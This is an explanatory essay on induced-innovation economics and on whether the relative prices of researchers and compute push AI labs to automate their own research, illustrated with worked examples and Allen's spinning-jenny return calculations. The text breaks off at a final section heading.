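# Relative input prices and the incentive for AI labs to automate their own research

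## What would it mean for prices to push an AI lab to automate its research?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large AI models and employ researchers to make each new model better than the last. The two main inputs to this research are people, who are scarce and expensive, and computing power, or compute, whose unit price has fallen for decades.

A firm in that position has a reason to use more machinery and fewer people. In 1932 the British economist John Hicks proposed that when one input becomes more expensive relative to another, firms also try to invent technology that uses less of it. Economists call this hypothesis induced innovation, and they have argued about it ever since. AI labs seem like a natural place for it to apply. They are already automating their own research, with AI systems doing tasks that human researchers used to do. The question is whether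 scarce researchers and cheap compute speed this up, and by how much.

### What goes into a research project

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. As an ordinary example, suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn faster if its training data came in a different order. Someone has to judge this idea more promising than twenty others, and someone has to write the code and prepare the data. The code then trains a few small models, some with the new order and some with the old, and the researcher compares them. If the new order works better, the lab repeats the comparison on larger models, because a method that works on a small model can fail on a large one. The lab makes the change in the model it plans to release only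 after these tests.

A lab's research staff supply the ideas and judgement, and until recently they wrote nearly all of the code. Experimental compute trains the test models. Tadepalli (2026) stresses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the two depend on each other, because research needs both ideas and the chips to test them.

Training compute is used for the last step, the long run that produces the released model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments at various scales, basic research, synthetic data (training material that models generate) and similar work. Epoch AI counts only the run that produces the released version as final, and it counts the trial runs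 that prepare for it as experiments. The sums have grown a great deal since then. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026.

The newest input is inference compute for research. Inference means running a finished model, and here the models run as agents, which carry out tasks of many steps on their own, such as writing a program, running it and fixing what breaks. Agents can already cover most of the four stages in favourable cases. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% of it, over 800 cumulative hours and with about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment. Humans still chose the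 problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

It is hard to say how much compute goes to agents. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), a launch announcement from July, reports that the share of research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the starting share, but it can't have been above 1%, and the current share may or may not be large. As of September, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, could find no data on what any lab spends on inference for research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they divide their compute, and includes a snapshot of the company's own metrics.

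(Labs also pay for data. Cunningham and colleagues treat it as an ingredient of the finished model rather than of the research, and it matters less for the choice between people and machines.)

### Prices, shares and elasticities

The relative input price is the price of one input divided by the price of another, here mostly the cost of a researcher divided by the cost of compute. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher costs $1 million a year and a chip rents for $20,000 a year. Then one researcher costs as much as 50 chips. If the rent halves and the researcher's pay stays the same, one researcher costs as much as 100 chips. Chips also improve, so a better measure of compute's cost is the price of a given amount of calculation. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses this measure, dividing a chip's rental price by the number of operations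 it performs.

An input's cost share is the fraction of total research spending that goes to it. A lab with 100 of these researchers and 5,000 of these chips, at the original rent, spends $100 million on each, so the cost share of researchers is 50%. A lab that minimizes its costs moves money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each buys the same amount of research. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's cost share then equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the lab adds 1% more of that input. With a 50% share, 10% more researchers on the same chips would raise research effort by about 5%. If the lab allocates its money badly, the share reflects only its managers' beliefs about each input's value.

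The elasticity of substitution, written σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by 1%. At σ = 2, for instance, a 1% rise in the relative price of researchers leads the lab to use about 2% more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu derive the relation from the same assumption that labs minimize costs:

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + a constant

Here K is experimental compute, L the number of researchers, w the price of a researcher and r the price of compute. The table applies the formula to the imaginary lab above after w/r, the price of a researcher measured in compute, has doubled.

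| σ | Compute per researcher | Researchers' cost share (before: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | 59% |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 50% |
| 2 | 4 times as much | 33% |

When σ is above 1, economists call the inputs gross substitutes, and the lab shifts so far toward compute that researchers take a shrinking share of the budget. When σ is below 1, the inputs are gross complements. The lab still buys more compute per researcher (unless σ is exactly zero), but researchers take a growing share of the budget. So the growth in labs' compute per researcher doesn't show whether σ is above or below 1.

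These markets do not always clear, so a firm may be unable to buy more of an input at the market price. The input's shadow price is what one more unit would then be worth to the firm. Say the chip still rents for $20,000 but no supplier has any left, and the best experiment on the lab's waiting list would be worth $60,000 per chip. The shadow price is $60,000, and that is the price that ought to guide the lab's decisions. A researcher who costs as much as 50 chips at the posted rent costs only as much as about 17 at the shadow price, which removes most of the apparent cheapness of compute.

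Something like this seems to be happening. OpenAI described a "compute-constrained world" in 2026, with demand for models growing faster than capacity. Research organizations ration compute internally instead of pricing it. *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, from the non-profit institute Ai2, describes a system of time budgets and fair shares that decides whose jobs run first. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, an AI researcher whose return cost Google $2.7 billion in 2024, told one of his teams less than two years later that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards. Google was short of both researchers and compute, so list prices are an unreliable guide to the incentive to automate. Researchers have a shadow price too, and it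 exceeds their pay wherever a lab wants to hire more people of the same quality but cannot find them.

### Substitution, adoption and invention

If researchers do become more expensive relative to compute, the easiest response is substitution, which means using fewer researchers with methods the lab already knows. A researcher who used to spend a week working out which three of thirty settings to test can instead test all thirty overnight. The lab runs more experiments per researcher without inventing anything. If chips became expensive again, researchers would go back to spending the week choosing which settings to test.

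A lab may also adopt a technology that already exists, as when it gives its researchers a coding agent. Adoption has costs, since people must reorganize their work and check what the agents produce, so a small change in prices may have no effect until the saving covers those costs. The clearest case is Anthropic, which released its agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. AI then wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company merged, and by May 2026 it wrote over 80%. But Anthropic ties the two upturns in output per engineer to improvements in the models, which first began to run code themselves and later began to work alone for long stretches. Better tools would have spread through the company even if relative prices had not changed, so the speed of adoption is poor evidence about prices.

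Invention is the response Hicks had in mind. The lab makes a technology that nobody has yet, for example by training a model specifically to do research. OpenAI has declared this aim. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, and reports that the company has reached an earlier goal, a "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also scores its new models on tests built from real research work, such as debugging research systems and improving another model. None of this shows why OpenAI is pursuing the aim, though. The project would count as induced innovation only if OpenAI started it, started it earlier, or made it larger because researchers are expensive and compute is cheap.

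Cunningham and colleagues make a related distinction between research that AI could automate and research that it has automated. They call research automatable once AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers. The research is automated only when labs adopt that AI, and slow uptake or regulation could keep humans in their jobs until then. Because the definition requires equal cost, the same AI system could meet it at one price of compute and miss it at another.

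Cheaper compute, however, is not enough to automate research fully. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a collection of tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only humans can. In the model, better technology lets AI do its own tasks with less compute and also shrinks the set of human-only tasks. A fall in chip prices resembles the first effect but does not directly produce the second. Because the tasks complement each other, the human-only tasks limit research progress no matter how cheap the others become. Prices can therefore push a lab to full automation only by changing what it tries to invent.

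### Why a lab is an unusual case

When labour is expensive, a farm can buy a tractor that another company designed without the farmhands' help, and the tractor burns fuel that the crop doesn't need. An AI lab that automates its research designs the automation itself, relies on the researchers whose work is being automated to help build it, and runs it on compute that the research also needs.

An AI lab's researchers build the systems that would replace them, so the firm that pays for their labor can also automate it, without relying on an outside inventor to respond to market prices. The lab also sells the models its researchers use, so savings on research pay need not cover the cost of development. A lab might build an excellent research agent purely because programmers elsewhere will buy it, which makes the influence of researchers' pay harder to detect.

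More unusually, agents run on the same kind of compute that experiments need. Whitfill and Wu consider the hypothetical moment when an AI can fully substitute for a human researcher. They count the artificial researchers by dividing the effective compute set aside for inference by the compute each one requires. (Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it.) If an artificial researcher needs two chips, the lab with 100 researchers and 5,000 chips can gain 500 researchers by giving 1,000 chips to agents. Its 600 researchers then share the remaining 4,000 chips for experiments, so each has fewer than seven chips, down from 50.

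So automation saves labor but makes compute scarcer. Better software helps by fitting more agents on the same chips, though the extra agents then need compute for their own experiments. Tadepalli concludes that a lab whose researchers get a boost from AI has a strong incentive to increase its research compute in proportion. If it can't get the chips, their shadow price rises and the price gap that made automation attractive narrows. How far it narrows depends on σ, because the shortage affects a lab less if it can make do with fewer experiments per researcher.

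### From automation to acceleration

Unlike a tractor, an AI system that does research can help build its successor. Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in human labour or physical compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls such an acceleration a "software intelligence explosion" when better software alone drives it, on a fixed stock of hardware. Neither is guaranteed once AI does all the research, because the growing number of artificial researchers may not make up for new ideas becoming harder to find.

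Cheaper chips cannot sustain such an acceleration, because both definitions hold physical compute fixed and a lab that keeps buying more chips no longer meets them. But cheap chips and expensive researchers might start the acceleration earlier, by leading labs to automate sooner, and leave the labs with more hardware when it starts. "By how much" then means how many months or years earlier a lab automates its research than it would have with the same scientific knowledge but cheaper researchers or more expensive chips. We cannot observe the same AI lab under different prices, but economists have studied what firms in other industries invented when the price of labour changed a lot.

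## When does expensive labour lead firms to invent labour-saving technology?

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), John Hicks tried to explain why so many inventions let firms produce the same output with fewer workers. He argued that a change in relative input prices is "itself a spur to invention". If capital grows faster than the workforce, labour becomes more expensive relative to machinery, so inventors look for ways to use less labour.

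Hicks said little about how this would work. Thirtle and Ruttan (1986), in *The Role of Demand and Supply in the Generation and Diffusion*, survey the debate that followed and find a fuller account in his later writing. A major invention sets off a boom, which leads to a shortage of workers and raises wages. Growth would then gradually end if high wages did not lead to a second round of inventions that save labour, which Hicks called the "children" of the original one. (A boom in AI that raises researchers' pay, and so leads labs to automate research, would fit this pattern.) But Hicks never made clear whether the children were new technology or only a different use of existing technology, and many economists suspected they were only a different use.

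### Why would a firm care which input it saves?

The economist W. E. G. Salter raised a harder objection in 1960. A firm wants to reduce its total costs, whichever input the saving comes from. When labour costs rise, Salter wrote, "any advance that reduces total cost is welcome". For the imaginary lab that spends $100 million a year on researchers and the same on compute, an invention that saves $5 million of compute is worth exactly as much as one that saves $5 million of salaries.

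Salter also argued that labour is never more expensive to a competitive firm than other inputs, relative to the value each adds at the margin. The firm hires until the last worker adds only as much value as they cost, and it buys machines on the same principle. After a wage rise, it cuts employment until the last dollar spent on labour again adds as much value as the last dollar spent on anything else.

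This disagreement is partly about definitions. Salter treated every design that engineers could work out from existing scientific knowledge as already available, so he counted a firm's switch to a new design of this kind as substitution rather than invention. Thirtle and Ruttan call his rejection of induced innovation semantic for this reason. By his definition, a lab that trains a research agent with known methods is also substituting.

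The rest of the objection is more serious, and the answer depends on what inventions cost. Salter's firm welcomes inventions as they turn up, but a firm that has to pay for its inventions and can't pursue them all must choose between them. Suppose researchers' pay rises by half. At the old headcount, a method that lets the lab do without 5% of its researchers now saves $7.5 million a year instead of $5 million, while a method that saves 5% of the compute still saves $5 million. If the two are equally hard to invent, the lab should now pursue the one that lets it use fewer researchers.

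The economist William Fellner replied that even if both inputs are equally good value today, a firm that expects labour to keep getting more expensive has a reason to start saving it now. This seems right for inventions that take years to develop. Fellner also pointed out that a firm may not be able to hire as many people as it likes at the going wage, because when an input is scarce across the whole economy, each firm pushes up the price by hiring more of it. That is a fair description of a few labs recruiting from the same small pool of researchers.

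### Choosing among technologies that do not exist yet

In 1966, Syed Ahmad modelled how a firm chooses which technology to develop. The firm in his model has a fixed amount of inventive skill and time, enough to develop any one of many possible technologies. Each technology would let it produce a given output with a different range of combinations of labour and machinery. Ahmad combined these ranges into an "innovation possibility curve", which shows the least labour the firm would need with each amount of machinery if it developed the technology best suited to that mix.

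For example, suppose a firm can develop any one of three designs with the same effort, and a machine costs $1 a day. The table shows the firm's daily cost at three wages.

| Design | Workers | Machines | Cost at a wage of $1 | Cost at $3 | Cost at $6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly mechanized | 10 | 10 | **$20** | $40 | $70 |
| Partly mechanized | 6 | 18 | $24 | **$36** | $54 |
| Heavily mechanized | 4 | 28 | $32 | $40 | **$52** |

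The firm in Ahmad's model considers only total cost, as Salter said it would, but it still develops a more labour-saving design each time the wage rises. Soon after a wage rise, it can only substitute other inputs for labour within its existing technology, but over several years it can invent a new one. Yujiro Hayami and Vernon Ruttan extended the model to farming, where the combine harvester might replace the reaper once labour has become expensive relative to land.

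The weak point is Ahmad's assumption that scientific progress makes all designs easier to develop in the same proportion, which he warned might not hold. If new knowledge makes the heavily mechanized design much easier to develop than the others, firms will choose it even if wages stay the same. So when high wages coincide with labour-saving inventions, that alone does not show that the wages caused the inventions. This problem is acute in AI, where researchers have become expensive in the same years that AI systems became able to do some of their work.

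Other economists then accounted for the cost of each direction of research. Kamien and Schwartz (1968), in *Optimal "Induced" Technical Change*, found that the best direction for a profit-maximizing firm with a fixed research budget depends on the firm's starting technology, relative input prices, and the cost of each kind of improvement. In the 1970s Hans Binswanger let the firm choose the size of its budget too. According to Thirtle and Ruttan's summary of his results, a firm does more research on saving an input when it expects to spend more in total on that input over the invention's useful life, so the input's unit price is only one factor.

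The difference matters for a lab because its staff vary widely in pay. Suppose a lab employs 20 star researchers at $10 million each and 1,000 engineers at $600,000 each. A star costs almost 17 times as much as an engineer, but in total the lab spends $200 million on stars and $600 million on engineers. If both jobs were equally hard to automate, the lab should start by automating the engineers' work.

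### The frontier that fell from the sky

Charles Kennedy had taken a different route in 1964, and it avoided relative prices altogether. He assumed that firms face a trade-off each year between making labour more productive and making capital more productive, and that the more they have of one, the more of the other they must give up to get a little extra. He called this trade-off the innovation possibilities frontier. His firms pick the point on it that reduces unit costs fastest:

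rate of cost reduction = s · g_L + (1 − s) · g_K

Here s is labour's share of costs, and g_L and g_K are the growth rates of labour's and capital's productivity. Suppose firms can choose to raise labour's productivity by 2% a year and capital's by 4%, or both by 3.2%, or labour's by 4% and capital's by 2%. When labour's share is 50%, the balanced option is best, because it lowers costs by 3.2% a year, while the other two lower them by 3%. When labour's share is 70%, the option that raises labour's productivity the most is best, because it lowers costs by 3.4% a year.

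In this model, expensive labour matters only if it changes labour's share of costs. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu stresses in his 2014 retrospective, *Localized and Biased Technologies*, that the result is therefore less simple than Hicks's sentence suggests. As in the imaginary lab, a rise in researchers' relative price increases their cost share only if σ is below 1. A firm of Kennedy's kind would then put more effort into making researchers productive, whereas if σ is above 1, it would put more into making compute productive.

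Kennedy wanted to explain why labour's share of national income had stayed roughly constant. If σ is below 1 and labour's share rises, firms work on raising labour's productivity, which brings the share back down. In 1965 Paul Samuelson added the frontier to the standard model of economic growth and derived the same kind of stability.

Samuelson still had doubts about the frontier, and in 1973 William Nordhaus argued against it at length. Kennedy had set out to explain the direction of technology, but his explanation relies on a frontier that he assumed. Nobody in his model does the research that produces the frontier, and it stays the same no matter how many discoveries firms have already made. Nordhaus thought it more likely that the easy ways of raising labour's productivity would run out. The frontier would then change shape, and the long-run outcome would depend on how scientific knowledge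 happened to develop. He had argued earlier that the model was consistent with competition in only about one case, where "a new book of blueprints falls from the sky every period".

Acemoglu explains why the economists of the 1960s didn't replace the frontier with firms that pay for research and maximize profit. Suppose a firm doubles its workers and machines, and output doubles. If it also doubles the productivity of both, output quadruples. A firm that can buy all of these at fixed prices always gains by growing, so no size maximizes its profit. Kennedy's rule of reducing unit costs as fast as possible avoided this problem, but a profit-seeking firm wouldn't follow it. Only around 1990 did growth theorists, above all Paul Romer, develop a better approach by modelling inventors who hold a monopoly on what they invent.

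### Scarce inputs and large markets

In Acemoglu's (2002) *Directed Technical Change*, the direction of invention depends on profit. Some firms in the model invent technology and others use it. Some inventions work with labour and others with a second input, which could be capital or another type of worker. Inventors choose which kind to develop by comparing the profits they would earn from patenting each and charging a markup.

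Acemoglu (2024), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, a set of lecture slides, derives the comparison step by step for skilled and unskilled workers. With capital, K, in place of the skilled workers and labour, L, in place of the unskilled, the value of a new technology for capital relative to one for labour is:

V_K / V_L = (p_K / p_L)^(1/β) · (K / L)

Here p_K and p_L are the prices of the goods made with capital and labour, and β is each input's share of the cost of making its goods. The rest of the cost is for the machines that inventors sell. The price term creates the price effect. When labour is scarce, the goods made with it are expensive, so a technology that produces more of them earns more. The ratio K/L creates the market-size effect, since a technology for capital sells better when there is more capital to use it with.

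Scarce labour therefore makes technologies for workers more profitable by raising the price of the goods workers make, but less profitable by shrinking the market for those technologies. The elasticity of substitution determines which effect is stronger. If buyers can't easily replace the goods that labour makes, a shortage of labour raises the price of those goods a lot, and the price effect is stronger. If buyers can easily switch to goods made by capital, the price barely changes, and inventors focus on technologies for capital because their market is larger.

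Inventors keep working on the more profitable type until the two are equally worthwhile. The long-run balance of technology is then:

N_K / N_L = η^σ · γ^ε · (K / L)^(σ − 1)

N_K is the stock of technologies that make capital more productive, and N_L is the stock of those that make labour more productive. The term η measures how easy it is to invent technologies for capital compared with labour, and γ measures how important goods made with capital are to buyers. The elasticity of substitution between goods made with capital and goods made with labour is ε, which lies on the same side of 1 as σ.

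When labour becomes scarcer relative to capital, so that K/L rises, the direction of invention depends on the sign of the exponent σ − 1. Inventors shift toward making labour more productive if σ is below 1, and toward making capital more productive if σ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and the balance does not change.

The table shows the effects of doubling K/L. The last two columns give the price of labour relative to capital as a multiple of its starting value.

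| σ | Technology for capital relative to labour | Labour's relative price, before technology adjusts | Labour's relative price, after it adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 times | 4 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 | unchanged | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1.5 | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 2 times | 1.4 times | unchanged |
| 3 | 4 times | 1.3 times | 0.5 times |

When labour becomes scarce, invention lowers its relative price from the level scarcity had pushed it to, except at σ = 1. This is true even at σ = 0.5, where the new technology makes labour more productive. If workers need machines to do their jobs, doubling what each worker can do soon leaves too few machines to go round, and employers want fewer workers. A tool that makes researchers more productive can therefore be labour-saving. At σ above 2, technology shifts so far toward the abundant input that scarce labour ends up relatively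 cheaper than it was before it became scarce. Acemoglu puts most estimates of σ for skilled and unskilled workers between 1.4 and 2. Economists have not settled its value for AI labs.

Hicks was therefore right that invention is biased against the input that has become scarce. But prices may not be the main influence on what gets invented. At σ = 2, doubling K/L doubles the stock of capital's technologies relative to labour's, while doubling η, the relative ease of inventing for capital, quadruples it. If AI research suddenly makes it easier to build machines that do research, this could easily affect what labs invent more than any plausible change in pay would.

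### When scarce labour discourages invention

Invention can shift towards saving labour even as the total amount of invention falls. Economic historians such as H. J. Habakkuk and Robert Allen have made the stronger claim that expensive labour made technology advance faster. Acemoglu worked out when this could be true in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010).

Scarce labour encourages technological advances if better technology lowers labour's marginal product, which is the extra output a firm gets from one more worker, and discourages them if better technology raises it. When better technology makes an extra worker less useful, an extra worker also makes better technology less useful, so the technology is worth most where workers are few. For example, a robot that packs boxes is most valuable to a warehouse that can't find packers. If the technology is instead a scanner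 that every packer carries, it is most valuable to a warehouse with many packers, and demand for scanners halves if half the packers leave.

Acemoglu illustrates the case where expensive labour encourages innovation with a technology that shifts tasks from labour to capital, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. In the model's units, employment starts at 1/64, the wage at 4 and the technology at 0.75. The government sets a minimum wage of 5. Inventors respond by raising the technology to 0.8, and employment falls by 49%, to 1/125. If the technology had stayed at 0.75, employment would have fallen by only 28%, so induced innovation accounts for much of the job loss. Total output can rise or fall, because the economy has better technology but fewer people at work.

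But the encouraging case is hard to get from the models economists use most. In the standard choice, the Cobb-Douglas production function, σ equals 1 and better technology always raises labour's marginal product, so scarce labour always slows technology down. A more general model allows other values of σ, with labour and capital as the only inputs and output that doubles when both double. In that model, technology that makes capital more productive still raises labour's marginal product, and technology that makes labour more productive lowers it only if σ is smaller than capital's share of costs. For a lab that spends half its budget on compute, σ would have to be below 0.5.

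Expensive labour may also change technology without advancing it. Suppose every firm pays the full cost of its own technology and nobody else benefits from it. Each firm will then already use the technology that gives it the most output after that cost. A wage rise leads firms to choose a different technology, but with the old workforce it would give them no more output after that cost than the one it replaced. Acemoglu finds advances only where firms had too little technology, either because inventors charge a markup or because one firm's discoveries help others. The second reason probably applies to AI labs, since their methods tend to spread to competitors.

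The result can also differ between industries and eras. Acemoglu thinks the machines of the late 18th and 19th centuries may well have lowered labour's marginal product, but today's technology may not. He also answers the objection that wages have risen for two centuries while technology improved. In a multi-period version of the model, past advances raise wages even though each new step, taken alone, lowers labour's marginal product.

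### Machines that take over tasks

Better technology is most likely to lower labour's marginal product when it takes over whole tasks from workers. Joseph Zeira published an influential model of this kind in 1998. Production consists of many tasks, and either labour or capital can do each of them. In the version that Acemoglu sets out, firms automate a task when

R · k < w · l

where R is the rental price of capital, k the capital needed for one unit of the task, w the wage, and l the labour needed for the same unit. The left side is the machine's cost per unit of output and the right side is the worker's. Firms automate every task for which k/l is below w/R, so a higher wage or cheaper capital extends automation to tasks at which machines are less efficient.

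Suppose a researcher costs $500 an hour and a chip costs $2 an hour, so the ratio of the two prices, w/R, is 250. An AI system needs 10 chip-hours to replace an hour of routine coding, 100 to replace an hour of debugging, and 1,000 to replace an hour spent choosing the next experiment. The lab automates coding and debugging and leaves the choice of experiments to people. If the price of chips halves, w/R rises to 500, but the lab automates nothing more because no task needs between 250 and 500 chip-hours. It would start to automate the choice of experiments only when chips cost less than 50 cents an hour. The effect of a price change on automation therefore depends on how many tasks have chip-hour requirements close to w/R.

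Scarce labour tends to encourage invention when new machines replace workers. Displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks, where each extra worker adds less output. Acemoglu shows that better technology always lowers labour's marginal product in a version of the model with land as a third input and tasks that substitute easily for one another. In 2018 Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo made the same cost comparison central to their theory of automation, and added inventors who choose between automating old tasks and creating new ones for people.

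### Paying for the invention

The comparison of unit costs assumes that the machine exists. Somebody has to invent it first, and the cost of doing so is the same whether the firm uses the machine once or a million times. *The Simple Microeconomics of Induced Innovation* describes the innovator's profit as the total saving in running costs minus the spending on research. (This holds unless the invention is so good that the innovator would gain by charging less than the old technology costs.) If inventing the machine costs F, and each of N units costs w with a worker and m with the machine, the invention pays only if

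N · (w − m) > F

Suppose a lab could spend $24 million to build an agent that sets up experiments. Each setup costs $2,000 with a researcher and would cost $500 with the agent. The agent would save $1,500 per experiment, so the lab would break even at 16,000 experiments. A lab that expects to run 20,000 experiments while the agent is useful would save $30 million and should build it. A lab that expects to run 10,000 would save only $15 million and shouldn't, even though it pays the same prices.

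If the researcher's cost rises to $3,000, the saving becomes $2,500 per experiment and the break-even point falls to 9,600 experiments, so the lab with 10,000 experiments should now build the agent. Hicks's hypothesis holds for this lab, but the same rise in pay doesn't change the decision for a lab with 5,000 experiments, which still falls short of the break-even point, or for one with 20,000, which would have built the agent anyway.

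Even at a given scale, the relative price alone doesn't determine whether automation saves a lab money. At the original prices, a researcher costs four times as much as the agent. A smaller job that costs $200 with a researcher and $50 with an agent has the same ratio, but the saving is only $150, and the lab would need 160,000 such jobs to recover $24 million. Cheaper compute also has a limited effect on the saving. If the agent's running cost fell from $500 to nothing, the saving on the original job would rise by a third, to $2,000, and could go no higher unless researchers' pay went up.

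For an AI lab, F also depends on these prices, because the people who build the agent are researchers too. Suppose half of the $24 million is their pay and half is compute. When researchers' pay rises by 50%, F rises to $30 million and the break-even point falls only to 12,000 experiments instead of 9,600, so the lab with 10,000 experiments again doesn't build the agent. If the price of compute halves, by contrast, F falls to $18 million, the agent's running cost falls to $250, and the break-even point drops to about 10,300. In this example, a 50% rise in pay and a halving of compute prices have effects of similar size, and neither alone makes the agent worth building for the smaller lab.

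N can change as well. If a better model replaces an agent after six months, the lab has only six months of experiments over which to recover the agent's cost, unless the work on it carries over to the next one. A lab that also sells its agent can include its customers' tasks in N, and these may outnumber its own many times over. If higher pay leads the lab to do less research, N falls while the saving per experiment rises. Even if F had stayed at $24 million, a lab that responded to the rise in pay by cutting its planned experiments from 10,000 to 9,000 would have had too few to justify the agent.

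## Did expensive labour cause mechanization in Britain and America?

In the early nineteenth century the United States had a lot of cheap, fertile land and few people to work it. Most workers could earn a good living by farming, so factory owners had to offer wages that would keep them off the land. American factories also came to use machines for jobs that British craftsmen still did by hand. Erwin Rothbarth connected these facts in 1946, in an article on why American industry was more efficient than British industry. (He also thought that the larger American market mattered.)

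The British historian H. J. Habakkuk developed the argument in his 1962 book *American and British Technology in the Nineteenth Century*. He noticed that cheap land in America raised the pay of unskilled workers more than that of skilled ones. The machines of the time replaced unskilled workers but often took skill to build and run. An American manufacturer who mechanized therefore needed fewer of the workers whose pay was furthest above the British level, and more of those whose pay was closer to it. Habakkuk thought that most of the resulting inventions modified existing machines, and that scarce labour also made Americans quicker to scrap old equipment.

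Peter Temin objected in 1966 that capital was expensive in America too. Interest rates were higher than in Britain, and a manufacturer has to pay for a machine years before it has earned back its cost. So it isn't obvious that American labour was more expensive relative to machinery, which is the comparison that matters. Also, if an American and a British firm use the same methods and sell at the same price, the American firm can't pay more for both labour and capital and still break even. It must have some other advantage, such as cheap materials, a protective tariff or better methods. If it has better methods, they may be the reason it can afford high wages, rather than the result of them.

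Paul David argued in 1975 that a difference in prices can have lasting effects even if nobody sets out to save labour. Firms choose the cheapest existing method, then get better at using it. Suppose a pair of boots takes 10 hours by hand, or 6 hours plus $3 of machinery. At $1 an hour, the hand method costs $10 and the machine method $9. At 50 cents an hour, they cost $5 and $6, so only firms that pay the higher wage use the machine. After some years of practice, those firms need just 4 hours and $2 of machinery. The machine method would then cost $4 at the lower wage, so firms with cheap labour switch to it too, although they would never have started using it themselves.

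David's account doesn't need to explain how inventors respond to wages, but it works only if the mechanized method has more room for improvement than the hand method, which high wages can't guarantee.

### The return on a spinning jenny

The economic historian Robert Allen made a similar argument about eighteenth-century Britain, most fully in his 2009 book *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*. Britain had high wages and cheap coal, so machines that replaced labour with capital and energy became profitable there first. The first steam engines, for example, burned so much coal that they were worth running mainly at coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing. Britain had many of these mines, and engineers there spent decades making the engines more efficient.

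Allen's main example for the other half of the argument, expensive labour, is the spinning jenny. A woman at a spinning wheel drew out and twisted one thread at a time. In the mid-1760s James Hargreaves, a Lancashire weaver, built a machine on which one wheel turned a row of spindles. The usual model for home use soon had 24 spindles and cost about 70 shillings, while a spinning wheel cost a shilling or less.

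Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, calculated whether a spinner would have gained by buying one. Her choice resembled that of the lab deciding whether to build an agent, except that Allen also takes into account how long the savings take to arrive. The formula is:

J = the sum, over years t = 1 to n, of (w · ΔL − m) / (1 + r)^t

Here J is the price of the jenny, w a spinner's wage for a full day, ΔL the number of days of labour saved each year, m the yearly cost of maintenance and n the jenny's life in years. The unknown is r, the annual rate of return. The labour saved is:

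ΔL = Y · D · (1 − 1/P)

Y is the number of days a year on which the spinner works, D the fraction of a full day that she spends spinning, and P her hourly output with the jenny as a multiple of her output with the wheel. In what Allen considers the likeliest case, she spins on 250 days a year for 40% of the day, which comes to 100 full days. The jenny triples her output per hour, so she can spin the same yarn in 33 days and saves 67. Allen gives the jenny a life of ten years and sets maintenance at 10% of its price. The rest is arithmetic:

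| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the jenny | 840 pence | 2,800 sous |
| Wage for a full day | 6.25 pence | 9 sous |
| Price of the jenny in days' wages | 134 | 311 |
| Value of labour saved per year | 417 pence | 600 sous |
| Maintenance per year | 84 pence | 280 sous |
| Net saving per year | 333 pence | 320 sous |
| Years needed to recover the price | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| Annual rate of return | 38% | 2.5% |

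Other investments at the time returned about 15%, so the jenny was a very good purchase in England and a bad one in France. For India, Allen estimates a return of −5.2%, so ten years of savings would have recovered only about three-quarters of the jenny's price. He warns that the Indian figure is conjectural, because he had to infer the price of a jenny there and the wages of Indian women.

The jenny's higher price in France explains the poor French return at least as much as low wages do. At the exchange rate Allen uses, two sous to the penny, a jenny cost about two-thirds more in France than in England. If French spinners had kept their own wages but paid the English price, their return would have been about 22%, and the jenny would have been worth buying. If they had paid the French price but earned English wages, their return would have been about 15%, which is right at the threshold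 for buying one.

Several of the inputs are guesses. Allen found prices only for larger workshop jennies, so he halved them. The maintenance cost comes from a hand-operated spinning machine that the Indian government promoted in the 1950s. To allow for this uncertainty, he repeated the calculation with output per hour rising two, three or four times and with spinners working 30%, 40% or 50% of the day. The English return ranged from 12% to 59%, and was below the 15% threshold in only one of the nine cases. The French return ranged from −22% to 15%, and reached the threshold in only one case.

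The pattern of adoption fits these results. Britain had about 20,000 jennies by 1788. France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in state-supported factories, although the French government had obtained a jenny in 1771 and tried to popularize it.

Allen then considers the cost of inventing the jenny. Hargreaves worked on it for about three years with support from a local farmer and merchant, and Allen doubts that the whole project cost more than £500. By the English figures in the table, about fifty jennies would together save £500 over their lifetimes, after subtracting their purchase price. French spinners had no reason to buy the machine, so there was no saving in France to offset the cost of inventing it. High wages alone weren't enough to make the invention worthwhile. The Dutch Republic also had high wages, but it had no cotton industry and so no market for a cotton-spinning machine.

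### Would the jenny have sat idle?

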